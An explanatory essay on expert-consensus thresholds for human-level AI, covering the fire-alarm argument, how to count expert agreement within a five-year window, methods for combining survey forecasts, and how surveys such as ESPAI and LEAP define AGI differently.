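# Expert-consensus thresholds for human-level AI: what it would mean for most computer scientists to agree it is five years away

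## What the threshold is and why someone would want one

An expert-consensus threshold is a rule for acting on a possible event once enough members of a stated group of experts think it is likely enough and close enough. One such rule for artificial intelligence is to act when most computer scientists agree that a learning system will match humans in every field within five years. A learning system is software that picks up its abilities from data or practice, rather than from rules a programmer wrote by hand. Software with abilities that broad is often called artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Nobody knows when AGI will arrive and preparing for it is costly, so people may want to wait until experts agree that it is close.

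The action can be anything from a law to a change of career. The condition has five variables:

- The group is the set of people whose opinion counts. "Computer scientists" takes in many who have never trained a neural network.
- The required share is the fraction of the group that must agree. "Most" suggests more than half.
- The required confidence is the lowest probability a person must give the event to count as agreeing. The rule as worded has no figure for this at all.
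- The capability is what the system must be able to do, here to match humans in every field.
- The horizon is the number of years ahead that the forecast covers, here five.

In 2020, Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher then at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, defined a similar threshold for a forecasting competition run by the research organisation Ought. He asked when a majority of AGI researchers would agree with the safety community's concerns, rather than when AGI would arrive. He started with the 1,000 best-paid AI researchers in industry and the 1,000 most-cited in academia, and kept those whose work was related to AGI. The threshold would be met when half of them understood the main safety concerns and thought at least one needed solving before anyone built superintelligent AGI.

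People could misread the threshold even with all of that written down. One commenter went through the 20 most-cited AI researchers, judged that about nine qualified, and guessed that seven of the nine would agree. The commenter then noticed that this calculation left out researchers who did not understand the concerns, whom Shah counted in the denominator, and revised the guess to about a third.

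### Dates as probabilities

Few experts could honestly name a single year when AGI will arrive, but they can spread 100% of their belief over the possible years, keeping a portion back for "never". That spread is a probability distribution over arrival dates. A hypothetical researcher might give AGI a 10% chance of arriving in the next five years, a further 20% in the five years after that and 30% more over the following fifteen, leaving 40% for later or never. Adding up these portions gives the cumulative distribution, which is the probability that AGI will have arrived by each future year. For this researcher, it is 10% after five years, 30% after ten and 60% after twenty-five.

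A rule with a five-year horizon uses only one point on that curve. If the required confidence is 50%, this researcher does not count as agreeing, even though they think AGI is more likely than not within twenty-five years.

Few people have such a curve already in mind, so someone has to draw it out of them by survey, interview or structured discussion, a process forecasters call elicitation. Shah's entry is a useful example because he wrote out his steps. He put about 25% on the majority never forming, which left roughly 75% for it forming at some point. He thought the median of that 75% was about 20 years away, so he gave about 35% to the next 20 years. He put another 10% or so on the majority forming only after 2100, which left about 30% for the years in between.

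All this took him half an hour. After reading other people's arguments, he raised his estimate of the chance that a majority already agreed from 0.1% to 3%, and of "after 2100 or never" from 35% to 40%. The middle of a distribution like this can be fairly reliable even when its ends are close to guesswork, which matters for a rule based on the earliest dates.

### Opinion, capability and calendar

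A warning rule can depend on expert opinion, a demonstrated capability or a calendar date. A calendar rule, such as starting in 2030 or revisiting the plan every six months, is the crudest. Nobody can dispute whether the date has come, but the rule doesn't allow earlier action in response to new evidence.

A capability trigger is met when an AI system passes a stated test, whatever experts expect. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) recommend such triggers to governments. For example, planners would have to revise any assumption that AGI is far off once AI systems could finish multiweek software projects on their own, or once AI had substantially automated more than half of AI research. The advantage of such a trigger is that people can observe when it is met, though they can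 still disagree about what it means. When the program AlphaGo beat the best human Go players, an observer could conclude that general methods had advanced a long way, or that Go was easier than it had looked.

An opinion rule can be triggered before there is anything to test. A capability trigger gives early warning only if whoever wrote it guessed correctly which lesser feat would come shortly before human-level AI. With an opinion rule, the experts make that guess and can change it every year as they learn more. However, the rule measures belief, and experts can expect human-level AI too early or too late.

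### The fire-alarm argument

Shah thought the majority view among experts matters, even if a minority might be right, because decision-makers defer to it. In his account, a company will accept the extra cost of a safer technique only if its decision-makers think the technique is necessary, and they take their views from senior AI researchers. He thought governments would probably defer to prestigious experts too.

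A more ambitious argument grows out of a 2017 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the dangers of AI, who maintained that there is no fire alarm for AGI. With one premise added at the end, his reasoning becomes a case for the threshold:

1. People who notice an ambiguous sign of danger react less in company than they would alone, because nobody wants to look frightened.
2. The signs that AGI is close are ambiguous and will stay ambiguous.
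3. What frees people in this position is common knowledge that reacting is acceptable.
4. A measured and published agreement among experts would create that common knowledge.

A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Yudkowsky points out that a ringing fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door, because most alarms are false. Yet people leave when the alarm rings and stay seated when they see the smoke. He infers that the alarm works socially, by letting each person leave knowing that nobody will think them silly.

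The evidence for the claim about company comes from an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. They had people fill in a questionnaire in a small room, alone or in threes, while they let in white smoke through a vent and watched through a one-way mirror. According to a social psychology text from CNM, a community college in New Mexico, people on their own noticed the smoke in about five seconds, and 75% of them reported it within four minutes. The groups took more than 20 seconds to notice it, and someone had reported it in only 12% of them by the four-minute mark. In five of the eight groups nobody ever reported it, even though smoke filled the room by the end.

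The gap is wider than those percentages suggest, because only one person in a group of three needs to speak up. If each member had independently had the same 75% chance of reporting the smoke as people who were alone, the chance of all three staying silent would have been 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25, or under 2%. About 98% of groups should therefore have reported it, but only 38% did. Yudkowsky also cites a version in which each participant sat with two actors told to look unconcerned, and only 10% of participants reacted.

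Eight groups is a small sample, but the general pattern has much broader support. CNM's text describes a 2011 meta-analysis by Fischer and colleagues, covering more than 105 studies and 7,500 participants, which confirmed that people help more when fewer others are present. The difference was smaller when the need for help was unambiguous. This fits the argument, since a clear public signal is supposed to remove the ambiguity that keeps people from acting.

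It is less clear why groups sit still. Yudkowsky attributes it to embarrassment. Latané and Darley leaned towards a milder explanation, that people fail to see something as dangerous when those around them look relaxed, as Katja Grace notes in *Beyond fire alarms* (2021), an essay for AI Impacts, a group that surveys AI researchers. Psychologists call the result pluralistic ignorance, in which everyone is unsure and takes the others' calm as evidence that nothing is wrong. Participants who had stayed put later told the experimenters they had decided there was no fire. They thought the smoke was steam, air-conditioning vapour or, in two cases, a "truth gas" meant to make them answer the questionnaire honestly.

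Another experiment by the same pair is even harder to explain by embarrassment. Participants in separate rooms heard someone on an intercom having what sounded like a seizure. Of those who believed they were the only listener, 85% went for help, compared with 31% of those who believed four others were listening. Participants couldn't see one another, so they had little reason to fear looking foolish. The usual explanation is diffusion of responsibility, in which each person assumes that someone else will act.

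How a threshold should be designed depends on which of these explanations is right. If the problem is false calm, a good survey helps directly because it replaces guesses about what other people think with their answers. If people are afraid of embarrassment, a published majority gives them something to cite. But if everyone already knows about the danger and expects someone else to act, publishing that fact won't get anyone to act. To counter this diffusion of responsibility, a threshold has to specify who does what once it is met.

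### Could a published consensus be the alarm?

Yudkowsky himself concluded that no alarm is coming. He argued that some respected person will be able to explain away any sign short of a running AGI, and that even inventors have misjudged how near their own inventions were. By his argument, anyone who waits until it is plainly acceptable to worry will wait too long.

He proposed a test for people who say they are too uncertain to act. Suppose you give AGI a 50% chance of arriving within some number of years. Now suppose everyone else on Earth gives it the same chance, and everyone thinks a particular policy is the right response to it. If everyone's agreement makes acting feel much easier, then uncertainty about the date wasn't what was stopping you.

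The scenario Yudkowsky asks people to imagine is very nearly an expert-consensus threshold with a policy attached, so one reply to him is that somebody could try to create one. Grace, who disagrees with him about much else, gives the best argument for this, which is that people designed fire alarms, installed them and taught one another to leave when they ring. She suggests that the news that Stephen Hawking considered AI a problem was more like a fire alarm than AlphaGo was, because a person had taken responsibility for the judgement. She also recommends survey results as "citable evidence" that worried people can point to besides their own fear. Her example is a 2016 survey in which the median machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction.

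The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, published in May 2023, was something like a trial run. In one sentence, signed by many well-known researchers, it put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The organisers wrote that they meant it "to create common knowledge of the growing number of experts" who took such risks seriously. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) recounts that António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, responded in less than two weeks with proposals for the global governance of AI, and spoke of "alarm bells" that were loudest from the developers themselves.

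Fisher and Severini think Guterres overestimated how much experts agreed. Experts disagreed about whether AGI would be a threat or a blessing, and even about whether AI was on course to transform society. That seems right, and any open letter has this weakness. People who disagree don't sign, so the signatures don't show what share of experts agree. An expert-consensus threshold would at least specify which experts to count and what share of them must agree. It would also include a date. The statement had none, so someone could sign it while thinking AGI was a century away.

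### Grace's objection

All of this assumes that alarms work by creating common knowledge, and Grace doubts that they do. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, an alarm also rings, but the participant seated among actors stays in the room. The psychologist who ran it told her that the participants were real but that his team never wrote it up, so it is little better than an anecdote. In another filmed experiment, people who hear an alarm wait around, getting more nervous, until someone in a vest tells them to leave. Ten people died in a fire at a Woolworths store in Manchester in 1979, all in the restaurant, where some diners reportedly wanted to finish their meals.

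These cases are awkward for the theory because common knowledge requires certainty about what everyone else takes the alarm to mean. If people sometimes ignore alarms, nobody can be certain of this the next time one goes off.

Grace lists more mundane things that alarms do. They wake people who are asleep, make an unbearable noise, and give a cautious person a reason to get up that does not depend on their own judgement. In schools and dormitories, they are also backed by an authority who will be annoyed with anyone who stays. She grants that people react more slowly to danger in groups, but she is not sure the groups are always wrong, since three people have more information between them than one. She rejects the idea that groups are totally paralysed until an alarm goes off. In her account, concern usually builds gradually, as one person mentions a smell, another agrees, and a third goes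 to look.

Grace supports this with some history. Worry about recombinant DNA began with a few scientists and grew, despite opposition from colleagues, into the Asilomar conference on the risks of such experiments. For the ozone layer, the closest thing to an alarm was a 1976 report in which the US National Academy of Sciences found strong support for the depletion hypothesis. National bans on CFCs seem to have followed, but smaller groups had been worried and investigating before the report. I think the ozone case supports both sides if such a report needs authority as well as agreement, but Grace treats the report as one step in an escalation.

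If she is right, exactly when a survey passes 50% matters less than the fire-alarm argument implies. A rise from 10% of computer scientists to 30% would already make the subject easier to raise in a meeting. Sarma and colleagues give another reason not to delay all preparation until a majority agrees. Defence planners prepare for an attack while still disagreeing about how probable it is.

The threshold can still serve as a commitment despite Grace's criticism. Rules set in advance let people take precautions without looking frightened, just as students who leave a dormitory when the fire alarm rings are only following the rules. Grace similarly advises anyone who wants an alarm for AI to choose the measure early and get people with authority to agree in advance on what it means and which precautions follow. Such an agreement holds only if nobody can dispute afterwards whether the condition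 was met, and the words "most", "agree" and "within five years" are all open to dispute.

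## What "most agree it will happen within five years" can mean

Suppose the group contains n experts. At time t, each expert i gives a probability P_i that the capability will have arrived by t + 5, five years later. The group meets the threshold at time t when

(number of experts with P_i(arrival by t + 5) ≥ p) ÷ n ≥ s

where p is the required confidence and s is the required share. Whoever applies the formula compares each expert's probability with p, which turns it into a yes or a no, and then counts the yeses. The comparison discards a lot. With p at 50%, an expert who says 51% counts exactly as much as one who says 99%, and an expert who says 49% counts for as little as one who says zero.

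When s is one half, this is the same as asking whether the median expert's probability reaches p. If the experts are ranked from most sceptical to most convinced, everyone above the middle expert gives a probability at least as high, so at least half reach p exactly when the middle expert does. A larger required share makes the result depend on someone nearer the sceptical end, such as the expert a third of the way up the ranking under a two-thirds rule. An even-numbered group has two middle experts and can split exactly in half, so the rule has to specify whether half is enough.

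A survey can ask experts for the probability that human-level AI will arrive by 2031, or for the year by which they think its arrival is 50% likely. If the experts are perfectly consistent, those who give a probability of at least 50% are the same ones who name 2031 or earlier, so both questions produce the same count.

### Two panels of ten

Suppose a majority rule with p at 50% is applied to two hypothetical panels of ten experts. On the split panel, six experts say 51% and four say 1%. On the worried panel, four say 95% and six say 45%.

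| | Split panel | Worried panel |
|---|---|---|
| Share at or above 50% | 60% | 40% |
| Median probability | 51% | 45% |
| Mean probability | 31% | 65% |

The split panel meets the threshold and the worried panel doesn't, even though the worried panel's mean is more than twice as high. Everyone on the worried panel puts the probability at 45% or higher, while four people on the split panel think the event is nearly impossible.

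A decision-maker who doesn't know which expert to trust might weight them all equally, which makes their own probability the panel's mean. Suppose that preparing costs C and avoids a loss of L if the system arrives within five years. Preparing is worth it on average when the probability is higher than C ÷ L. If preparing costs a tenth of the loss, any probability above 10% is enough, and both panels justify it. If it costs half the loss, only the worried panel does, and at 80%, neither does. Under a majority rule at 50%, the decision-maker would prepare for the split panel but not for the worried one, which no ratio of C to L justifies.

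So the worried panel should cause more worry, at least to someone who weighs the experts equally. The rule instead leads people to act on the split panel's forecast and ignore the worried panel's. When precautions are cheap, only ignoring the worried panel does harm. When precautions cost 40% of the loss, acting on the split panel's forecast does harm too, because people would have done better to keep the money.

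Counting heads is still less vulnerable to exaggeration than averaging, which matters in a rule that gives people a reason to exaggerate. The four people who say 95% may privately believe 45% and be exaggerating to get attention. If so, they have raised the mean from 45% to 65% but have not moved the median. A minority can never push the median outside the range of everyone else's answers, whereas one person in a panel of ten can move the mean by up to ten points.

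The drawback is that small changes near p have large effects. If two members of the split panel drop from 51% to 49%, agreement falls from 60% to 40%, while the mean falls by less than half a point. Lowering p to 45% would let both panels pass. Alternatively, the rule could require either a majority of members or the mean to reach 50%.

### A window that keeps moving

The rule's five years always start from the present, so the deadline keeps moving forward. This has an odd consequence for experts whose view of the future doesn't depend on the date.

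Suppose an expert thinks the system has the same chance of arriving each year until it does. Statisticians call this a constant hazard. If the hazard is λ per year, the probability of arrival within h years is 1 − e^(−λh). If the expert's median arrival date is 20 years away, λ is ln 2 ÷ 20, or about 0.035, and the expert's probability of arrival within five years is 1 − e^(−0.173), or about 16%.

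If a year passes without human-level AI and the expert learns nothing else, their median is still 20 years away and they still see a 16% chance of arrival within the next five years. The same is true after a decade, so this expert never reaches 50% without news. Reaching 50% would require a hazard of ln 2 ÷ 5, or about 0.139 per year, which is four times their current hazard and amounts to roughly a 13% chance of arrival each year.

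The required confidence makes a large difference here. For experts with a constant hazard, each value of p corresponds to a particular median:

| Required confidence | Yearly hazard needed | Median arrival |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.021 | 33 years away |
| 25% | 0.058 | 12 years away |
| 50% | 0.139 | 5 years away |
| 90% | 0.461 | 18 months away |

An expert whose median estimate is 20 years away therefore agrees if p is 10% and disagrees if it is 25%. Depending on how strongly someone reads "will", "will happen within five years" could reasonably mean any probability in the table that is 50% or higher, and 90% is arguably the most natural reading.

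If the whole panel thinks this way, the system could arrive without the threshold ever having been met, even if the experts made no mistake. If the true hazard is 0.035, 16% is the correct answer every year until the system arrives.

Other experts do reach the threshold just by waiting. Someone who is sure the system will arrive within 40 years and spreads their probability evenly over that period also has a median of 20 years. They start by giving 12.5% to the next five years. After 30 years without an arrival, only ten years remain, so they give 50% to the next five. If the rule used a fixed deadline instead, the constant-hazard expert's probability would fall as the deadline approached, from 16% with five years left to about 10% with three years left.

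Real forecasts have sometimes receded much like the constant-hazard expert's. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) compared a 2019 survey of machine learning researchers with a 2016 survey of a similar group. The combined forecast in 2016 reached a 50% chance of human-level AI in 2058, 42 years away. In 2019 it reached 50% in 2060, 41 years away. Zhang and colleagues also resurveyed people from the 2016 group, and for the 49 they could match, the date moved from 2062 to 2076. That sample is too small to rule out chance, but these researchers had not come closer to agreeing on five years.

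News can quickly change when researchers expect human-level AI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that in a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, the date by which they gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task was 13 years earlier than in a survey the year before. Someone who checks the threshold every three years could miss most of a shift like that.

Someone also has to decide whether the threshold still counts as met if agreement later drops below it. Some of the change between surveys will be due to chance. In a random sample of 289 people, the number whose answers produced Zhang and colleagues' 2019 forecast, the share who agree can easily differ by six percentage points from the share in the whole group. Requiring two surveys in a row to meet the threshold would prevent most false alarms, but if the surveys are annual, waiting for the second would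 use up one of the five years.

### Three answers and a fitted curve

The formula requires each expert's probability for the next five years, which the big surveys of AI researchers mostly haven't asked for. The best-known is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which AI Impacts runs among people who publish at leading AI conferences. In the 2023 round, half the respondents gave the probability of reaching a milestone within each of three set periods, the shortest being ten years. The other half gave the number of years until the milestone was 10%, 50% and 90% likely.

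If p is 50%, we can count agreement among people who gave years by checking how many put the 50% point at five years or less. People who gave probabilities are harder to classify. Someone who gives 30% to the next ten years cannot consistently give 50% to the next five, so they don't agree. Someone who gives 60% to the next ten years may or may not agree.

Analysts address this by fitting a curve to each person's three answers and using it to estimate the missing value. Earlier analyses of ESPAI used the gamma distribution, a family of curves with two adjustable numbers, one for shape and one for scale. A curve with two adjustable numbers usually can't match all three answers exactly, so the analysts chose the one with the smallest total squared error.

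*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), a reanalysis of the 2023 data for AI Impacts, found that when the gamma curve couldn't match all three answers, it often matched two almost exactly and missed the third badly. The miss was always at the 10% or the 90% answer. One respondent gave a 90% chance of a milestone being reached within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which multiplies the odds several hundredfold.

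The cause is the squared error, which treats a five-point miss as equally bad anywhere on the scale. But going from 50% to 55% changes the odds only slightly, while going from 94% to 99% raises them from about 16 to 1 to 99 to 1. Adamczewski recommends using log loss instead. If the respondent's probability is q and the curve's is r, the penalty for that answer is −[q log r + (1 − q) log(1 − r)], which grows without limit as r approaches 0 or 1 if the respondent was not certain. He also replaced the gamma with more flexible curves that pass through all three answers.

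None of this changed the combined forecast much, because most of the original fits were acceptable and the errors in the rest had little effect once he combined everyone's forecasts. The errors could matter more for a head count, because whether a person counts as a yes at five years depends on the early end of their own curve, and the bad fits went wrong at the ends. Even a curve that passes through all of a person's answers is a guess about the years before the earliest answer.

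A gamma curve also poorly represents the view that the milestone will never be reached because, as Zhang and colleagues note, it always climbs to 100% eventually. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019), which surveyed attendees of three AI conferences in 2018, treated any answer above 5,000 years as "never" and left it out of the numerical analysis. Of the 164 people who completed the survey, 15 gave such an answer for systems able to do 99% of the tasks people are paid for.

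Leaving out the experts who think the system will never arrive could be enough to meet a threshold. Suppose that 46 of 100 experts agree that it will arrive within five years, and nine think it never will. Agreement is 46% with those nine included and just over half (46 of 91) without them. The formula can include them, because an expert who thinks the system will never arrive gives the next five years a probability of zero and counts as a no.

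A survey can also ask separately whether the event will ever happen, but readers then have to combine that answer with the one about timing. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey from April and May 2026 that asked the institute's panel for the probability that most panellists will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. The median expert said 80%. The panel was also asked when this would happen if it happened at all, and the experts' median answer was 2050. Someone who held both views would give about 40% to agreement by 2050, since half of 80% is 40%. They would reach 50% somewhere between 2050 and 2065, since the experts gave 75% by 2065 on the same condition, which is 60% overall.

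### Combining the experts

Counting how many experts agree doesn't require combining their forecasts, but most published surveys report a combined forecast. Readers who want to know whether a threshold is close will usually find a single curve, and what they can learn from it depends on how the individual forecasts were combined.

Averaging the years that respondents give works badly because nothing limits how large an answer can be. In the 2023 ESPAI, the median respondent among those asked for years thought machines had a 50% chance of being able to do every occupation within 70 years, while the mean answer was about 784,000 years. In Gruetzemacher and colleagues' much smaller survey, the median answer for a 50% chance of a single broad system able to do 99% of human tasks was 50 years, and the mean was 106.

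Even without such outliers, averaging years often produces curves that are too confident. *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler, 2013) compared averaging experts' probabilities for a fixed value with averaging their values for a fixed probability. Averaging the values, which here are years, always gives the narrower forecast, but a narrower forecast is better only if it is still accurate. *Averaging Quantiles, Variance Shrinkage, and Overconfidence* (Cooke, 2022) could reject the hypothesis that this kind of average was statistically accurate in 28 of 49 studies of expert judgement.

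Earlier analyses of ESPAI averaged the probabilities for each year instead. Adamczewski used the median, though he had very low confidence that it was an improvement. He chose it because it gives the same curve whether taken across probabilities or across years. He suspected this was a theorem but hadn't found a proof. *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* (2013) proves it under certain conditions, for the same reason given earlier for the head count, as reaching 50% by 2031 is the same as having a 50% date of 2031 or earlier. The paper also shows that the median is better calibrated than the mean when the experts are themselves well calibrated and independent of one another. AI researchers are hardly independent, since they read the same papers and use the same models, and nobody can check their calibration on human-level AI until it arrives.

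On every milestone Adamczewski plotted, the median was lower than the mean in the early years, which matter most for the threshold, and higher in the later ones. Most respondents gave the early years very low probabilities, while a minority gave high ones, which pulled up the mean. A rule that required only low confidence, such as 10%, would therefore be easier to meet if it used the mean.

Zhang and colleagues used another kind of median. They fitted a gamma curve to each respondent's answers, then drew a single curve using the median shape and median scale parameters. This curve rose more steeply than the average of the probabilities, so the two can differ at five years even though both reached 50% at about the same date. The curve also cannot replace a count of experts. The median shape and median scale may come from different people, so the curve's value at five years need not be the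 median expert's probability.

### Odds or probabilities?

Many forecasters prefer to combine experts' answers by taking the geometric mean of their odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so 10% is 1 to 9. For n experts, the method is to multiply their odds together, take the nth root and convert the result back into a probability. The result responds much more strongly to extreme answers than the ordinary average does. In Adamczewski's example, one expert says 10% and another says 1%. The ordinary average is 5.5% and the geometric mean of odds gives 3.2%. If the second expert says 0.1% instead, the ordinary average falls only to 5.05%, but the geometric mean of odds falls to 1.0%.

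On the two panels of ten, it gives about 14% for the split panel and 74% for the worried one. The gap is even wider than with ordinary averages, and the majority rule ranks the two panels in the opposite order.

Whether a group forecast should move that far depends on how much an extreme answer should be taken at face value. *Average probabilities, not log odds*, an online essay, argues that it usually shouldn't be. In the essay's example, three experts forecast three outcomes, exactly one of which must happen. For AI, the outcomes could be arrival within five years, arrival later and no arrival. Each expert gives 50% to a different outcome and 25% to each of the others. By symmetry, the group should give each outcome a third. The geometric mean of odds gives each 32.5%, so the total is 97.5% instead of 100%.

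The essay's other main argument is about decisions where the stakes are high enough for small probabilities to matter. If one expert gives a disaster a 1% chance and another gives it 0.01%, the possibility that the 1% is right matters far more than whether the lower figure should have been 0.0000001%. A reader replied that the question is empirical, and that both the median and the average of log odds had far outperformed the mean in the cases they cared about. That is a good reason to use those methods for similar questions, but a weaker one for a single event decades away, where the aim is to decide whether to take precautions rather than to get the best score over hundreds of forecasts.

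The geometric mean of odds is unworkable for ESPAI because many respondents answered 0% or 100%. A single 0% makes the combined odds zero, or undefined if anyone else answered 100%. Adamczewski tried capping the extreme answers first, but the result depended heavily on where he put the cap. The geometric mean roughly matched the ordinary average when he treated every answer below 10% as 10% and every answer above 90% as 90%. That seemed too severe to him, since the survey had asked people when they would be 10% and 90% confident.

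None of these methods combines the independent evidence that different experts hold. The essay illustrates this with two experts who start at 10% and each find independent evidence that triples the odds, raising their estimates to 25%. Someone who knows about both pieces of evidence should triple the odds twice, from 1 to 9 up to 9 to 9, which is 50%. Yet the mean, the median and the geometric mean of odds are all 25%, and neither expert counts as agreeing if the threshold is 50%. The experts could fix this by sharing what they know before they answer.

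### One curve and the disagreement behind it

Adamczewski's table shows the combined effect of these choices. The rows for tasks and occupations come from two ESPAI questions that he treats as nearly equivalent: when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and when they could do every occupation. All the dates are based on answers from 2023. AI Impacts has since published a 2024 round, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*, so the table is more useful for comparing methods than for prediction.

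| Question and method | 20% likely by | 50% likely by | 80% likely by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks, mean of probabilities | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Occupations, mean of probabilities | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions together, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The survey's original paper has 2116 rather than 2110 for the 50% date on occupations. The mean does not reach 80% until 2843 because some respondents are nearly certain that the answer is "not for centuries". If a quarter of respondents give almost no chance to any date before 2800, the mean cannot reach 80% before then, even if everyone else is certain it will have happened. The median does not depend on how extreme those respondents are, which is why the combined forecast reaches 80% more than 700 years earlier.

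Adamczewski merged the two questions because he expected people to remember only one number. He looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found that seven reported a date for either question. Six of those gave only the date for tasks, which is much earlier, and none gave only the date for occupations.

He is far more confident about another change, showing the spread of opinion next to the combined curve. The shaded band in his plots covers the middle half of respondents. It runs from 1% to 60% for 2048, when the median is 20%, and from 25% to 100% for 2103, when the median is 80%. He also tried a band covering 95% of respondents, but it filled almost the whole plot.

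The band in earlier plots showed the statistical uncertainty in the mean. With so many respondents, that uncertainty is small, so the band was narrow, and a casual reader could easily have mistaken it for a sign of close agreement. Adamczewski acknowledges that some of the spread in his version comes from differences in how the survey worded its questions, but his version is still much closer to what someone applying a threshold needs to know.

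The band lets a reader check three required shares at once. For any future date, a quarter of respondents gave a probability at or above its upper edge, half gave one at or above the median, and three quarters gave one at or above its lower edge. The upper edge was 60% for 2048, so at least a quarter of respondents thought full automation more likely than not by then, although the median was well below 50%. A curve of mean probabilities cannot show this, because a mean of 31% could come from ten people who all say 31% or from the split panel.

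A survey designed for the threshold could avoid most of these difficulties by asking every expert for the probability of arrival by a date exactly five years away. Nobody would have to fit a curve, and experts who think it will never happen could answer 0%. The organisers could then publish the share of experts at or above several probabilities instead of only one. At 10%, 25%, 50% and 90%, the shares would be 60%, 60%, 60% and zero for the split panel, and 100%, 100%, 40% and 40% for the worried panel. Readers who saw both sets of figures would not think the split panel was the more alarming.

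## What "human-level in every field" can mean

Counting how many experts agree makes sense only if they are all forecasting the same event. If one expert pictures a very good office assistant and another pictures a machine that can also rewire a house, they may give dates decades apart without disagreeing about AI. Survey researchers have addressed this by defining the event, but their definitions differ.

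### Four definitions

Early pollsters mostly let respondents decide what "human-level" meant. In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists when computers would show intelligence "at adult human level". Müller and Bostrom (2016) describe that poll in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. They avoided such wording in their own survey of 2012 and 2013 because they found "human-level" elusive and thought it put some experts off.

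Müller and Bostrom coined the term "high-level machine intelligence" for a machine able to do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". One expert replied that they didn't know what a typical human was. Afterwards, Müller and Bostrom thought they should perhaps have specified what "most" meant, and whether it referred to most professions or to the professions most working people do. The two can differ greatly. If ten of an economy's 100 professions employ 60% of the workers, a machine that can do only the other 90 can do 90% of the professions but the jobs of just 40% of the workers.

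AI Impacts borrowed the term for its ESPAI surveys but defined it more strictly, so that HLMI arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". AI Impacts told respondents to think about feasibility rather than adoption, and to ignore any advantage that comes simply from being human, such as being accepted on a jury. It asked other respondents about full automation of labor (FAOL), which arrives when "for any occupation, machines could be built" to do it better and more cheaply than people.

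The Forecasting Research Institute used a fourth definition in spring 2026 for its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). It defined AGI as a commercially available system that can "outperform the 90th percentile professional human employee in every primarily non-physical occupation". The system must do so on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

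| Definition | Physical work | Human compared with | Cost | What has to exist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | Not mentioned | A typical human | Not mentioned | The machine |
| HLMI | Included | "Human workers" | Below human cost | The ability, whether or not anyone uses it |
| FAOL | Included | "Human workers" | Below human cost | Only the ability to build the machines |
| LEAP's AGI | Excluded | A professional better than 90% of colleagues | Up to five times human cost | A product on sale |

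These four definitions can't be ranked from easiest to hardest to meet. A system that did all office work superbly at three times the cost of a person would meet LEAP's definition but neither of AI Impacts'. A cheap robot that did every job about as well as the average worker would meet Müller and Bostrom's definition but not LEAP's. It might or might not count as HLMI, because that definition doesn't specify which human workers a machine must outperform.

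Even a careful definition can appear in two versions. A footnote to the Forecasting Research Institute's article describes AGI as beating "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That is a higher standard than the 90th percentile, since a lawyer at that level is very good but one in ten lawyers is better.

Workers also improve with help from AI. HLMI requires the machines, but not the workers, to be unaided, so on a literal reading, a machine working alone would have to outdo a person using that same machine. LEAP avoids this by comparing AGI with human performance in 2025. Zhang and colleagues did something similar in 2019 by asking about "every or almost every task" that people could do at the time.

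Feasibility matters most for a rule meant to give warning. For the narrower tasks in its 2023 survey, AI Impacts called a task feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could build a system to do it within a year if it chose to, so a capability can count before anyone has built it. Under LEAP's definition, by contrast, a company could run a system with the required abilities privately for a year and AGI would not yet exist, because nobody could buy it.

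### Tasks by 2047, occupations by 2116

Comparing one survey with another doesn't isolate the effect of a definition, because the respondents differ as well as the wording. The 2016 ESPAI had stricter wording than Müller and Bostrom's survey and produced later dates. On his blog Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander pointed out the difference in wording but thought the sample was a more likely cause, because many of Müller and Bostrom's respondents came from conferences on AGI and on the philosophy of AI.

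Asking the same people about several definitions gives better evidence. Müller and Bostrom report a survey of 21 attendees at a 2009 conference on AGI, who gave a 50% chance of a machine passing a school exam for nine-year-olds by 2030, passing the Turing test by 2040, and doing Nobel-quality research by 2045. (A machine passes the Turing test if people who converse with it can't tell it from a human.) Their dates varied by up to 15 years depending on the achievement.

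Of these, the Turing test was the easiest to assign a wrong date to. Johnson, a writer at the University of California, San Diego, reports that researchers there found in March 2025 that judges took the language model GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. Four academics at the same university have since argued in *Nature* that AGI is already here, which would leave no arrival date to forecast under their definition.

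The ESPAI surveys show a much larger effect. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reports that some participants in the 2023 round gave dates for HLMI and others for FAOL. The forecast based on 1,714 people gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2047, while the forecast based on 774 people gave FAOL a 50% chance by 2116, 69 years later. Yet occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation, and FAOL should arrive no later than HLMI.

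The gap probably isn't due to chance, because it has appeared in every round. It was 75 years in 2016 and 104 years in 2022. In its announcement of the 2022 round, *2022 AI expert survey results* (2022), AI Impacts openly described the headline date as "biasedly" leaving out the answers about full automation.

The gap is much smaller at low probabilities. The 2023 forecast gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and of FAOL by 2037. That gap is still large enough to affect whether some thresholds are met. If a rule had required the average expert to see a 10% chance of human-level AI within five years, AI researchers in October 2023 would have met it for HLMI but not for FAOL.

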